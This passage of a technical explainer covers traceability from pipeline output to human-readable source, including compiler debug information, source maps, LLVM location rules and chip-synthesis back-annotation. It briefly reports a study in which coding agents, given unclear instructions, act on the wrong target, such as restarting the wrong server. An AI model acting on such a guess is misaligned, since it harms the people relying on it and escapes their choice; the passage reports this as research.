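# Tracing the Output of Automated Pipelines Back to Human-Readable Sources

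## What a reviewer of automated output has to establish

Traceability is the ability to follow links between a finished product and the material it came from, in either direction. Engineers rely on it wherever automated steps stand between what a person writes and what a machine runs. A series of such steps is a **pipeline**. The **source** is the human-readable material that a person can judge, such as program text or a written instruction, and the **output** is whatever the pipeline produces from it. Output tends to be longer and harder to read than its source, and it can arrive faster than anyone could read it. The person approving it therefore mostly reads the source and trusts that the output corresponds to it.

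The developer guide for Amazon's AWS Cloud Development Kit includes a short program that declares a private network, a cluster to run software in, and a web service that runs six copies of a sample application behind a public load balancer. From this program, the kit generates a configuration template of more than 500 lines, and deploying the template creates more than 50 cloud resources. The program declares only three things, so defaults in the kit's library must account for most of the rest. A reviewer can read the program in a minute or two, but will not find out why a particular resource exists by rereading it.

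The person who approves the program answers for all 50 resources anyway. Some projects make this rule explicit for AI-written code. Linux kernel documentation, for example, makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole, and it forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line with which a contributor certifies a change. Practice elsewhere is looser. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) from AI agents receive no review comments, against 37.9% of those from people, although someone may have read them without commenting. The paper also raises the question of whether the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. They do if the agent is the author, but if the agent is a tool, they are checking their own work, like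 a programmer who reviews a compiler's output.

### Four kinds of pipeline

A compiler turns a program written in a language such as C or Rust into machine code. One line of the program may become a dozen processor instructions, or none if the compiler finds that the line does not affect the result. Many compilers can record which line each instruction came from, in what is called debug information.

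Chip design starts with a description, in a language such as Verilog, of how values move between storage elements at each clock tick. According to *InCoder-32B* (2026), a paper on a code-writing model for industrial use, engineers usually write and simulate this description, then a synthesis tool maps it to logic gates, and physical implementation follows. The description is the source, and the output is first a netlist, which lists the gates and the wires between them, and finally a physical layout. Sometimes another tool has generated the Verilog from a higher-level program, which makes the Verilog itself output. *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (2025) compares such generated Verilog with a hand-written version and finds the generated code so hard to follow that further tuning by hand is nearly impossible. A text written in a "source language" therefore counts as a source here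 only if a person can judge it.

In a data pipeline, programs filter, join and summarise tables to produce a report or a new dataset. The source consists of the input rows and the query text, and a wrong figure in the report can come from either.

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code. Its source is a person's instruction, sometimes with a longer specification attached. Its output is a diff, which lists the lines added and removed, plus any effects of the commands it ran. A log of the agent's steps may be the only evidence of those effects. The output can be much larger than its source. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a 926-word specification, and it produced a complete working coding agent, which then produced another coding agent from the same specification.

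### The term in requirements engineering

The word traceability comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software work that deals with statements of what a system should do. A 1984 standard called for the origin of each requirement to be clear. In 1994, Gotel and Finkelstein's *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* reported on a year of questionnaires, interviews and observation with more than 100 practitioners, who disagreed about what traceability was and why it kept failing. The paper defined it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards, which became the usual definition.

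Gotel and Finkelstein also distinguished tracing a finished specification forward into design and code from tracing it back to the people and statements that gave rise to it. They thought forward tracing could in principle be solved by a tool that automatically transforms the specification into a running program and repeats the transformation after every change. Most of the problems practitioners complained of were in tracing backward. The most common, which a compiler does not help with, was that they could not find or reach the people a requirement had come from. An instruction to an AI agent is hard to place in this division because it is often an unrefined wish of the kind that used to precede a specification, yet the agent goes straight from it to code.

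### Traceability as a relation

For measurement, we can divide the source into a set of pieces S and the output into a set of pieces O. A **source link** is a pair (s, o) that represents the claim that output piece o came from source piece s. The recorded links form a set L ⊆ S × O, and the true links form a set L*, which may be partly unknown. *R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem this way for requirements and code, and counts a link as true when the code implements the requirement fully or in part.

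Three properties of L matter to a reviewer. Correctness is the share of recorded links that are true. Completeness requires every piece of output to have a source and every piece of source to have an effect. Granularity is the size of the pieces, such as a file, a line or an expression within a line.

A toy program of four lines shows all three:

1. `price = read_number()`
2. `tax = 0.20 * price`
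3. `total = price + tax`
4. `print(total)`

Suppose a compiler turns it into six instructions and keeps a record of links, with one mistake and one gap.

| Output item | True source | Recorded source |
|---|---|---|
| A. Read the typed characters | line 1 | line 1 |
| B. Convert them to a number | line 1 | line 1 |
| C. Load the constant 0.20 | line 2 | line 2 |
| D. Multiply it by the price | line 2 | line 3 (wrong) |
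| E. Add price and tax | line 3 | line 3 |
| F. Print the total | line 4 | none (missing) |

Four of the five links in the record are true, so correctness is 80%. Five of the six instructions have a recorded source, and three of the four source lines have a recorded effect. A reviewer who follows the wrong link at D to explain an instruction that multiplies arrives at line 3, where the program adds. This looks like a compiler bug, but the error is in the link. A reviewer who starts from line 2 of the source finds a constant that the program loads and apparently never uses.

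Counting how many pieces have links does not reveal this mistake, because D has a link. Anyone can compute that kind of completeness from the record alone, but checking correctness requires independent knowledge of where each piece came from. The missing link at F is visible in two ways, because F seems to have no source and line 4 seems to have no effect. A reviewer cannot tell from the table whether F is a proper instruction that lost its link or something the pipeline added on its own.

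NASA's software engineering handbook bases a procedure on tracing in both directions. Tracing forward from the design can expose missing or incomplete functionality, and tracing back from the code can expose extra functionality. The handbook calls an element with no source an "orphan", and the project team must discuss with assurance staff whether it is necessary. If it is, they write the missing requirement.

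A reviewer needs to know the granularity of the links to interpret the other figures, including the correctness score. If the record linked all six instructions simply to "the file", every link would be true and no instruction would lack a source, but the reviewer would learn nothing. If the record linked them to expressions instead, C would point to the number `0.20` and D to the multiplication sign. Granularity also varies in work on requirements. Wang and colleagues allow the unit of code to be a file, a class or a single method, while *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) describes a technique that links individual sentences to individual methods.

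Real records can be far worse than the toy record, especially when nobody kept links at the time and a tool has to reconstruct them. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that AI-generated code typically comes without links to the prompt or requirement behind it. They tested language models on three standard benchmarks, in which typically only 1% to 5% of the possible requirement-code pairs are true links. A model given the whole codebase at once and prompted to prefer false links over missed ones found 80.9% of the true links on average, but only 17.8% of the links it proposed were true. An older method, which first picks out files that resemble the requirement and then judges each file separately, found 42.3% of the true links, and 43.6% of the links it proposed were true.

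Older methods, which match text by similar wording, can miss links. In one example, a requirement about tourists leaving feedback on a site traces to six files, but these methods find only the two whose vocabulary is close to the requirement's. Whether missed links or false links are worse depends on the use. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports that some practitioners worry most about false links, particularly in safety-critical work. The same paper treats false links as tolerable when an analyst will check each one, because the analyst can't check links that are missing from the list.

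### Four separate questions

Before approving output, a reviewer may want to answer any of the following questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Where did this piece of output come from?
2. Does anything in the output come from nowhere?
3. Does the output mean what the source means?
4. Is the record genuine?

A correct link from output to source does not establish that the output does what the source says. If instruction C in the toy program loads 0.02 instead of 0.20, its link to line 2 is still true, but every customer pays a tenth of the correct tax. *ReqToCode* (2026), which proposes writing references to requirements directly into code, makes the same distinction. A reference establishes that a relationship exists, but a reviewer must still check whether the code plausibly carries out the requirement's intent. Conversely, output that no source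 line accounts for does not necessarily change what the program means. For example, a compiler may insert an instruction that does nothing, merely to align the code in memory.

The reviewer also has to establish whether the record is genuine, which is a separate question about the evidence itself. A flawless table of links is useless if it describes last week's build, or if whoever tampered with the output also rewrote the table.

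The four questions do not cover whether the source was right to begin with, so the reviewer still has to judge that. If the tax rate should have been 25%, all four can have reassuring answers while the program charges the wrong amount. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits makes a similar point about compilers, which translate a program faithfully but do not try to prove it correct.

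### Translation and open-ended generation

Whether an output has the same meaning as its source has a definite answer only to the extent that the source determines what the output must do. When the source determines this, the pipeline performs **translation**. When several outputs that behave differently would all satisfy the source, the pipeline performs **open-ended generation**, and the choice among them has to depend on something other than the source.

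Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, give an exact test for the border. Write pre(x) for "x is a valid input" and q(x, o) for "the specification accepts o as the result for x". The specification is unambiguous if, for all x, o₁ and o₂,

pre(x) and q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂.

In words, any two acceptable results for the same input must be the same. A companion condition requires at least one acceptable result for every valid input. Otherwise, a self-contradictory specification would pass because it accepts no results at all. Their specification for the largest number in a non-empty list allows exactly one answer and has two lines: the result is in the list, and no number in the list exceeds it. Without the second line, any member of the list would be acceptable, and without the first, any sufficiently large number would be.

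In Djinnlang, a person writes only the specification, a language model writes the program and proofs that it meets the specification, and a conventional checker accepts or rejects the proofs. From the same 81-line specification for a data-compression program, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 448 lines of code and 2,339 of proof, while GPT 6 Astra wrote 72 lines of code and 206 of proof. The two programs must return identical results, so the models are translating the specification, as a compiler would, and Henniger and colleagues argue that there is almost never a need to read the code. The guarantee covers only results, not properties such as speed. On one set of hard Sudoku puzzles, the faster of two verified and optimised solvers took 0.13 seconds and the slower took 47.8.

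Ordinary instructions fall far short of passing the test. Trail of Bits gives the example of "add error handling to this function", which a model could satisfy by catching exceptions, checking inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log. *Position* (2026), a paper against replacing formal languages entirely with natural ones, treats such underspecification as a continuum. It also proves, under mild assumptions, that once a task is specific enough, describing it in natural language takes more effort than writing it directly in the target language. A reviewer who demands more detailed instructions is therefore also demanding more work. Formal specifications take effort too. An 81-line specification that produces 72 lines of code doesn't reduce the amount to read, and the specification of Djinnlang's own translator is 4,088 lines long, compared with 4,715 lines of implementation, though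 Djinnlang's designers did not try to keep the specification short.

When the source leaves a choice open, an agent may make that choice itself. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this on 69 families of system-administration tasks drawn from real incidents. The researchers varied how clearly each instruction stated the intent, the target and the possible extent of the damage, while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. Across five configurations of widely used agents, unclear targets were the main reason for acting on the wrong thing, and cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. If an instruction leaves the target unclear and the agent restarts the wrong server, a link from the restart to the instruction is accurate but doesn't show that anyone chose that server.

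## Source links carried through a compiler

A compiler can record source links while it works, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. It first turns the program text into a list of simple internal instructions and attaches to each one the file, line and column it came from. Then it runs a series of passes, each of which rewrites part of the list, usually to make the program faster or smaller. The compiler writes the locations that remain after the last pass into the finished file as debug information.

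The links are fairly easy to keep when optimisation is off, because every executable line becomes at least one instruction. An optimising compiler only has to preserve the program's externally visible effects, such as what it prints. It may reorder the steps in between, delete some of them, copy a function's body into the places that call it (inlining), or replace two instructions with one. Whoever writes an optimisation pass must decide what happens to the source locations in each case. If they decide wrongly, the program still runs correctly, so tests of its behaviour do not reveal the mistake.

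### Lines and variables in DWARF

On Unix-like systems, compilers mostly write debug information in the DWARF format, whose line table maps instruction addresses to source files and lines. Debuggers use the table to show which line a paused program has reached, and crash reports use it to name the line that failed. One line may have many addresses, for example when the compiler inlines it in ten places, but Di Luna, Italiano and colleagues point out in *Who's Debugging the Debuggers?* (2020) that DWARF allows each instruction at most one source line.

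Other entries describe variables. An optimised program may move a variable from place to place as it runs, so DWARF can give a separate description for each range of addresses. Stinnett and Kell (2024), in *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information*, give the example of a variable that occupies a processor register, then no storage at all, then the register again, and finally a slot in memory. In the second range, a debugger can still calculate the value using a formula that the compiler left in the debug information, which subtracts one register from another and divides by 4.

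Whole lines can survive in the same way. Suppose a program sets `x` to 1, adds 1 to it on each of the next two lines, and then passes it to a function. The compiler can replace the first three lines with the constant 3. The GNU compiler GCC already uses an extension to DWARF that lets a debugger step through the removed lines and show `x` changing, although the processor stays at one address. As of 2024, neither DWARF nor any proposed extension could do this for a branch that the compiler had removed.

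This helps only if the program still comes with its debug information. *Decompile-Bench* (2025), a paper on a dataset that pairs machine code with its source, notes that production builds typically lack it.

### Source maps

Tools often translate JavaScript from another language and squeeze it onto a few very long lines before a website sends it to a browser. Line numbers alone would be of little use there, so source maps record columns as well. The standards body Ecma International publishes the standard for source maps, ECMA-426. Its *Source map format specification* (2026), a draft dated 27 May, defines a source map as a structured text file that lists the source files and holds the links to them in one long string. Semicolons in the string separate lines of output, and commas separate segments, most of which link a position in the output to one in the source.

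`AAgBC` is one such segment. Each character is a base-64 digit, where A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, and the numerals and two symbols for the rest. A digit of 32 or more means that the number continues in the next character, and the total is that digit minus 32, plus 32 times the next digit. The size of the number is half the total, rounded down, and the number is negative if the total is odd.

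| Characters | Total | Result | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A` | 0 | 0 | column in the output |
| `A` | 0 | 0 | source file |
| `gB` | (32 − 32) + 32 × 1 = 32 | 16 | line in the source |
| `C` | 2 | 1 | column in the source |

Values in a source map count from zero, so a first segment of 0, 0, 16, 1 links the start of the output to line 17, column 2 of the first source file. Each later segment gives only the differences from the previous values. The output column resets on each line of output, while the other fields continue from line to line through the whole map. Storing differences keeps the file small, but one wrong line offset shifts every later link.

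A segment marks only where a link starts, so a tool finds the source of an output position by taking the last segment at or before it. Code that the compiler added on its own would therefore get the link of the code before it, unless the map ends that link with a segment that has only one field, the output column. In `AAgBC,U`, `U` decodes to 10, so the first ten columns of output come from line 17 of the source, and the output from there to the next segment has no source.

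Ecma International intends one-field segments for code with no corresponding source, such as code that a compiler generates. A reader cannot confirm from the map that a segment has one field for this reason. A tool may also silently treat output as having no source when a damaged four-field segment points to a source file that is not in the list. Conformance to the standard requires the right structure and a map that decodes without errors, but a map can meet both requirements even if every link is one line off.

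Two proposals would extend the source map format, but neither had entered the draft by 27 May 2026. In late 2025, the *Source Map Specification* project page of TC39, Ecma's JavaScript committee, listed Scopes at Stage 3 and Range Mappings at Stage 2 of a process that ends at Stage 4.

Scopes would do for JavaScript roughly what DWARF's variable entries do for machine code. Ecma International's *Draft ECMA-426* (2026), a March preview that includes the proposal, gives the example of a variable `foo` whose value a debugger can read from the expression `a` in columns 0 to 9 of the output and from `b` in columns 20 to 29, but cannot read in between. The proposal would also let a map record where a compiler inlined a function, and mark functions that the compiler assembled from other pieces of source so that debuggers can omit them from the list of active calls. The details were still changing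 in March, when szuend (2026), in *Scopes*, suggested requiring a position's ordinary link to point into the scope recorded for that part of the output, if both exist. A tool could then catch some wrong links by comparing two parts of the same map.

Range Mappings deals with the positions between segments. At present, every position from the start of one segment up to the next maps to the same point in the source. With a range mapping, a position five columns past the start of a segment in the output would map to a position five columns past the corresponding point in the source. This would suit tools that leave most of the text unchanged, such as those that only remove type annotations.

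### Preserving, merging and dropping locations

LLVM is the compiler framework behind the Rust compiler and Clang, a compiler for C and related languages. In 2020, its developers published *How to Update Debug Info*, a document with rules on what a pass should do with source locations. Di Luna and colleagues, whose bug reports influenced the document, knew of no earlier guidelines and had watched developers decide how to handle source locations one bug at a time. The document gives pass authors three options.

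A compiler pass should preserve an instruction's source location when the instruction stays in its basic block, a stretch of code with no branches into or out of its middle. This applies even if the pass replaces the instruction with a faster one. For example, when a pass replaces X + X with an instruction that shifts the bits of X left by one place, the shift keeps the line of the addition. Instructions reordered within a block also keep their lines, although a debugger will then seem to jump back and forth in the source.

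A compiler pass should merge source locations when one new instruction replaces several old ones. For example, if both branches of an if-statement store the same value in the same place, the compiler can replace the two stores with one and merge their locations. If the original stores were on different lines, the merged location normally loses its line number but keeps the function it belongs to. If the store then crashes the program, the crash report will still show the right function.

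In the remaining cases, the pass should drop the location. Suppose a loop calculates the same product on every iteration, and the compiler moves the calculation to just before the loop. If the instruction kept its original line number, a debugger would show the program inside the loop before it had entered the loop, and even on runs where it never does.

Stinnett and Kell write that compiler developers generally regard wrong debug information as worse than none, and describe a case in LLVM. A function read a value from memory into a variable and never used it. The compiler deleted the read and recorded the memory location so that the debugger could fetch the value from there. This worked until the program wrote something else to that location. The debugger then showed the new value as if it were the old one. The developers removed the record, and several variables lost all their debug information.

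This preference makes sense for a reviewer too. In the toy program of the previous section, the missing link at F would leave a reviewer with a question, but the wrong link at D would mislead them. Whether a link is misleading, however, depends on what it is used for. When LLVM moves a calculation out of a loop, it drops the link to the original line, even though that line is known, because someone using a debugger would take the link to show where the program has got to. A reviewer asking where the instruction came from would have wanted that link.

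Di Luna and colleagues report a similar dispute over a Clang-compiled program that executed an instruction from a certain line early, with no visible effect. The debugger stopped at that line, which the unoptimised program never reached. The developers decided this was a bug, although the debugger had arguably shown what the processor did. LLVM also makes an exception in the opposite direction, with an option that lets merged instructions keep one arbitrarily chosen line. Keeping locations distinct helps when LLVM uses samples from a running program to guide later optimisation.

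A dropped location does not always leave a visible gap. By default, an instruction without a location in LLVM inherits the last location set before it. LLVM writes "line 0", which means no source line, only if there is no earlier location to inherit. So when a pass removes a misleading link, the instruction may end up with its neighbour's line instead. Source maps need one-field segments to prevent the same problem.

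When a pass creates an instruction that has no suitable location, LLVM offers four labels for the reason:

- *Compiler-generated* means that the instruction does not correspond to any source code written by the user.
- *Dropped* means that a pass deliberately removed the location under the rules above.
- *Unknown* means that the compiler cannot determine the location, or that the location is ambiguous in a way LLVM cannot represent.
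- *Temporary* means that the instruction should never reach the finished program, so if it does, something has gone wrong.

With these labels, a reviewer could tell whether F in the toy program had lost its link or the compiler had added it, a distinction that also matters under aviation rules on untraceable machine code. But LLVM keeps track of the labels only in a special build meant for finding gaps in how it handles locations. An ordinary build treats all four as having no location. Pass authors who are unsure which label fits should use none, because developers can detect and fix an unlabelled gap much more easily than a wrong label.

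Developers can test a pass for such gaps with a tool called `debugify`. In real code, several instructions often share a line, so the loss of one location can go unnoticed. To prevent this, the tool gives every instruction its own artificial line number. It also adds artificial variables wherever it can. In LLVM's example, a function of five instructions receives lines 1 to 5 and two variables. The developer then runs the pass, and a companion tool, `check-debugify`, reports which line numbers and variables are missing. The two tools can also run before and after each pass in a sequence to show which pass lost the information. The check only looks for missing information, so a developer who wants to know whether a particular location ended up on the right instruction has to write a more specific test.

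### One instruction for two lines

Many processors can multiply and add in a single instruction. In the toy program, line 2 multiplies the price by 0.20 and line 3 adds the result to the price, so a compiler could replace instructions D and E with one that does both. LLVM does not merge the locations in this case. The product no longer exists as a separate result, and the new instruction produces what the addition used to produce, so it takes the addition's location, line 3. This link is true but incomplete. Line 2 still has a link from the instruction that loads 0.20, but its multiplication seems to have disappeared. (Whether the new instruction calculates the right total is a question for translation validation, which compares the meaning of a program before and after compilation.)

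A harder case comes from a GCC bug that Di Luna and colleagues reported, in a function with these four lines:

1. `if (g)`
2. `return &g;`
3. `a = 0;`
4. `return &g;`

Lines 2 and 4 return the same thing, so GCC used one instruction for both and made the assignment on line 3 depend on `g`. When `g` was 3, the program should have returned at line 2, but the debugger showed line 4. Linking the instruction to line 2 instead would have been wrong whenever `g` was zero. The compiler can avoid both errors only by leaving the instruction unlinked, but then neither return statement is linked to any output. Di Luna and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between correctness and completeness.

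They suggest that DWARF could allow several lines per instruction and let the debugger decide what to show. Ecma International already provides for this in source maps, where several segments can start at the same position in the output and a lookup returns all of their sources. For the combined multiplication and addition, a list containing lines 2 and 3 would be correct, because the instruction does the work of both on every run. For the return statements, each run uses only one of the two lines, and a plain list does not distinguish this case from the first. A reviewer could see every line the instruction came from, but would still need the value of `g` to work out which return statement the program reached.

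### How often links are wrong or missing

To find wrong debug information, Di Luna and colleagues generated random C programs that take no input, compiled each one with and without optimisation, and stepped through both versions in a debugger. Let L(opt) and L(unopt) be the sets of lines at which the debugger stopped, and let ⊥ stand for "no line". Their first test was

L(opt) ⊆ L(unopt) ∪ {⊥}.

The optimised program must not appear to execute any line that the unoptimised one never reaches. Three further tests compared the lists of active calls, the variables in view and the values of function parameters. The researchers also tried Rust programs. They found 34 bugs in total, 23 in LLVM's compiler and debugger, 8 in the GNU tools and 3 in Rust's.

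In April 2020, 1,000 programs compiled with Clang's debugger-friendly setting produced 1,956 violations, only 31 of which concerned lines. By late June, after developers had fixed 14 of the bugs, the same programs produced 7 violations. Three bugs had caused 1,941 of the original violations, so the count depended heavily on whether a few common faults were present.

These figures don't measure the share of links that are wrong, because the programs were random and the line test catches only links to lines that never run. The wrong link in the toy program, from D to line 3, would pass because line 3 does run. A compiler can also score well by keeping fewer links. In a separate experiment with 7,500 programs at each optimisation level, Clang had 54 line violations at its lightest level and between 3 and 5 at each heavier one. The researchers think this is probably because heavier optimisation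 discards more line information, which leaves less to be wrong.

Missing information is harder to judge, because optimisation makes some losses unavoidable and the unoptimised program does not show which. In *Where Did My Variable Go?* (2023, first released in November 2022), Assaiante, Di Luna and colleagues looked for losses that a compiler could have avoided. In one example, GCC's debug information gave no value for a variable that was always zero when the program used it. When the researchers moved the assignment to before a loop, the machine code stayed the same but the value became visible.

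They formulated three expectations about when a debugger should be able to show a variable and tested them on 1,000 random programs at several optimisation levels. The table counts each violation only once, even if it occurred at more than one level.

| Expectation | Violations, Clang | Violations, GCC |
|---|---|---|
| A variable passed to a function that the compiler cannot see into is visible at the call | 84 | 282 |
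| Constants and unalterable variables used to calculate a global value are visible on that line | 885 | 227 |
| A variable that has become unavailable stays so until the program assigns to it again | 121 | 134 |

The researchers reported 38 suspected defects, and developers had confirmed 24 by the time of the paper. Of the 35 in compilers, 4 involved a variable with no entry, 16 an entry with neither a value nor a location, 12 an entry that covered too few instructions, and 3 an incorrect entry. The researchers acknowledge that the expectations are informed guesses, so a violation does not prove a defect. Still, one fix in GCC reduced violations of the first expectation from 282 to 131.

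Stinnett and Kell measured how much of a program the debug information covers. For a variable v, let S be the source lines where v is in scope, D the lines where it has been given a value, and B the lines where the debug information describes it. Coverage is then

|B ∩ D| / |S ∩ D|.

Suppose `tax` in the toy program is in scope on all four lines, has a value on lines 3 and 4, and has a description only on line 3. Its coverage is then 1/2. Dividing by the whole scope would give 1/4, and would limit the score to 1/2 even with perfect debug information. Older tools divide by the whole scope and count bytes of machine code instead of source lines, so their results also depend on how many instructions the compiler used. When Stinnett and Kell compared their measure with the older ones on the version-control program Git, the correlation was only 0.656.

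They compiled Git with Clang 15 and GCC 13 and found that any optimisation reduced coverage significantly. Among the optimised builds, GCC's debugger-friendly setting kept the most coverage. Even moving variables from memory into registers lost a sizeable amount. The trends were the same on 5,000 random programs from the study by Assaiante and colleagues, though slightly fewer lines were covered and more variables were available. Their measure does not check whether a description is true, so a compiler could improve its score by adding false ones, and the score fell when LLVM's developers removed the misleading note about a deleted memory read.

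More recent papers describe the same problems without measuring them. *Literate Tracing* (2025), which presents a tool for documenting programs with examples of their execution, reports that wrong line numbers can make the effects of one line appear at an earlier or later one, and that some lines have no location in the finished program. It notes that many programs can be compiled without optimisation, which makes them easier to debug. The Linux kernel cannot be compiled this way. Even when a program can be, a reviewer who traces the unoptimised build is examining a different output from the one that will run.

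Because optimisation and inlining make matching by DWARF alone "incomplete and error-prone", *Decompile-Bench* collects all the source lines recorded for a machine-code function, uses them to look for the matching source function, and filters out poor matches. The resulting links join whole functions, so they can be right even when some of the line numbers are wrong, but they do not show which source line an instruction came from.

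## Back-annotation and reconstructed links in chip design

A compiler is usually one program, and its passes can hand source locations to each other. A chip design goes through several programs, often from different companies, and the source locations often get lost between them. Designers therefore work with two kinds of source link. A tool makes a **carried link** when it reads the source, and every later step passes the link on. A person or program makes a **reconstructed link** afterwards by comparing the output with the source.

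### From circuit description to layout

Most digital circuits consist of registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next, and logic, which computes the next values from the current ones. Suppose the toy program were a circuit with registers called `price`, `tax` and `total`. The synthesis tool would turn the Verilog line `total <= price + tax;` into hardware that stores the sum in `total` at the next tick.

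The tool builds this addition from gates that handle single bits. To add two one-bit numbers a and b, it needs two gates. One outputs the sum bit s, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the other outputs the carry bit c, which is 1 if both are. Together they give s + 2c = a + b. Longer numbers need more gates for every bit, and the tool may share some of them with other calculations. The tool also often flattens the design, removing the boundaries between the designer's modules much as a compiler inlines functions. The netlist of a single processor core can have more than 100,000 gates, and nothing in it marks a particular group of them as an addition.

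Next, placement sets the position of each gate on the chip, and routing sets the paths of the wires. The result is the layout, which a factory can use to make the chip.

A signal has to get from one register to the next within a clock cycle, so the slowest path limits the speed of the chip. The delay of a path depends partly on its wires, so designers cannot calculate it accurately until they have the layout. Engineers use "back-annotation" for two ways of carrying such late information back to an earlier description of the chip. In one, a tool writes delays onto the gates and wires of the netlist. In the other, a tool or a person traces a gate, or a whole slow path, to the source lines that produced it.

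### A delay written onto the netlist

Tools exchange delays in a text file in the Standard Delay Format (SDF). IEC's *Delay and power calculation standards* (2004), the international edition of the SDF standard, credits Rajit Chandra with designing the original version in 1990 at the design-software company Cadence. Because no chip exists yet to measure, a program called a delay calculator computes the delays from the netlist and data about the library's gates and the wires. It has to estimate the wires before layout but can use the real ones after routing.

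MCADCafe's *13.5 Cell Models*, a page from a chip-design textbook, gives an example with one inverter, a gate whose output is the opposite of its input. The library's typical delays are 0.056 nanoseconds for the output to rise and 0.050 for it to fall, which assumes that the output has nothing to drive. The SDF file replaces them with 1.151 nanoseconds for a rise and 1.363 for a fall. Its entry names the path that the delays belong to, from input pin `i` to output pin `zn`, and lists a minimum, a typical and a maximum value for each delay, though the three are equal here. Another version of the file adds a wire delay at the input, of 0.021 nanoseconds for a rising signal and 0.025 for a falling one. A simulator gives these times for the output:

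| Event at the input | Library delays | SDF gate delays | SDF gate and wire delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises at 5 ns | 5.050 ns | 6.363 ns | 6.384 ns |
| Falls at 10 ns | 10.056 ns | 11.151 ns | 11.176 ns |

In the last column of the first row, the rising input takes 0.021 nanoseconds to arrive and the output takes 1.363 nanoseconds to fall, so the output changes 1.384 nanoseconds after the input. The inverter takes more than 20 times as long with the SDF delays as it does with the library figures.

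Analysis tools can all read the same SDF file, which keeps their results consistent, although IEC notes that some simulators have to treat negative delays as zero. The file identifies the inverter by its name in the design, and a simulator that starts from a different level of the hierarchy may need a different name. Once the delays are in place, a synthesis tool can use them to improve the logic, as MCADCafe's *16.4 Information Formats* explains. A designer who wants to rewrite the slow part by hand learns from the file which gate is slow, but still has to find the source line it came from.

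### Links that the tools carry

Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, keeps source links in an attribute called `src`. According to YosysHQ's *Notes on Verilog support in Yosys*, the part that reads Verilog attaches a file name and line number to the components and wires it creates, and later steps carry these along. When a step combines several items, the new item receives all their locations, separated by vertical bars, whereas LLVM would normally drop the line number.

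This works only if each step copies the attribute. In March 2026, abhinavputhran's *async2sync* corrected a step that had been creating wires without it. In *Src attribute preservation*, Rob was looking for a way to carry `src` on components through ABC, the program that Yosys uses to optimise logic and map it to gates. ABC already had a table of equivalent signals, but it seemed to be a snapshot and did not follow the signals through later changes.

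A link can also survive but point to the wrong kind of source file. In *Preserving RTL provenance (component context) through Yosys synthesis and AIG mapping*, a thread on the Yosys forum, a user of an older version found that the `src` attribute of most gates pointed to Yosys's own source files, such as `aigmap.cc`. The code in those files had created the gates, but the user wanted to know which part of their own design each gate came from.

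In a reply in the same thread, jix explains that wires keep their links better than gates do. When a step replaces one gate with five, the wires at the edge of the replaced area stay the same without being tracked. Jix suggests finding the wires that occur in both the source and the netlist, then linking everything between them in the source to everything between them in the netlist. These links become coarser as the tool optimises more. If it both splits and merges gates, no clear correspondence remains between individual gates and pieces of source.

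Chisel, a circuit language embedded in the programming language Scala, adds another stage because its compiler generates Verilog. The compiler writes the Chisel file, line and column into the Verilog as comments called source locators. *How to decipher comments in generated Verilog from chisel?* (2019), a copy of an answer on the forum Stack Overflow, gives an example in which line 27 declares a wire `notA`, line 29 sets another wire, `a`, to 0, and line 30 sets `notA` to the opposite of `a`. The compiler works out that `notA` is always 1 and generates this Verilog:

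`assign notA = 1'h1; // @[BoringUtilsSpec.scala 27:20 BoringUtilsSpec.scala 30:10]`

Both locations are correct, but the comment leaves out line 29, which is the only reason the wire is always 1. A reviewer who wants to know why the wire never changes has to open the source and trace `a` by hand.

According to the same answer, locators are plain text that the compiler may change or delete at any point, so they are only a debugging aid. Chisel's compiler gives much stronger guarantees for annotations, which are a separate way to attach data to parts of a circuit. It updates annotations when it renames or transforms those parts.

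*Tywaves* (Meloni, Hofstee and Al-Ars, 2024) uses annotations to carry type information as well as locations. A Chisel designer can define a register whose values have names such as `IDLE`, but the generated Verilog contains only numbers. A waveform viewer, which displays a simulation's signals over time, therefore shows a number where the designer wrote `IDLE`. Tywaves adds a step to the Chisel compiler that records each item's type and the names of its possible values. An extended version of CIRCT, the compiler that produces the Verilog, writes this information to a separate file, which the viewer combines with the simulator's output. In a demonstration on a small processor, the viewer showed instructions by name and grouped related signals as in the source. The extra step runs only in a debug mode, which designers don't need when compiling for synthesis, so Tywaves does not link the netlist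 to the source.

### Why links disappear between tools

Chisel records source locations as comments in the Verilog it generates, and the next tool can ignore comments. *Aligning Netlist to Source Code using SynAlign* (Garg and Renau, 2025) reports that synthesis tools from other suppliers often discard the locations that a language's own compiler has preserved, and that the tools have no shared way of passing them on. To keep the links, a supplier would have to handle them in every step that rewrites the circuit. The Chisel developers began embedding source information in 2016 and have had to keep updating it in later releases.

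In a typical project, the engineers who write the source and those who produce the layout make up for the missing links by meeting every week to work out which source lines the slow paths come from. Some teams avoid flattening because it makes the netlist harder to trace, even though they lose some optimisation.

### Reconstructing links by matching

Garg and Renau's program, SynAlign, works without special support from the tools that turn the source into a netlist. It treats the source and the netlist as two networks and looks for corresponding wires, which chip designers call nets. Typically only 5% to 20% of net names survive synthesis, but most tools keep the names of registers and memories where possible, partly because logic equivalence checkers also rely on them.

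Suppose `price`, `tax` and `total` have kept their names, and a designer wants to know where a net called `n57` came from. SynAlign can use five kinds of match:

1. Anchor points are nets with the same name in both networks, together with the inputs and outputs of the whole design. SynAlign first evens out differences in spelling, such as `var_1` and `var[1]`. `price`, `tax` and `total` are anchor points, but `n57` is not.
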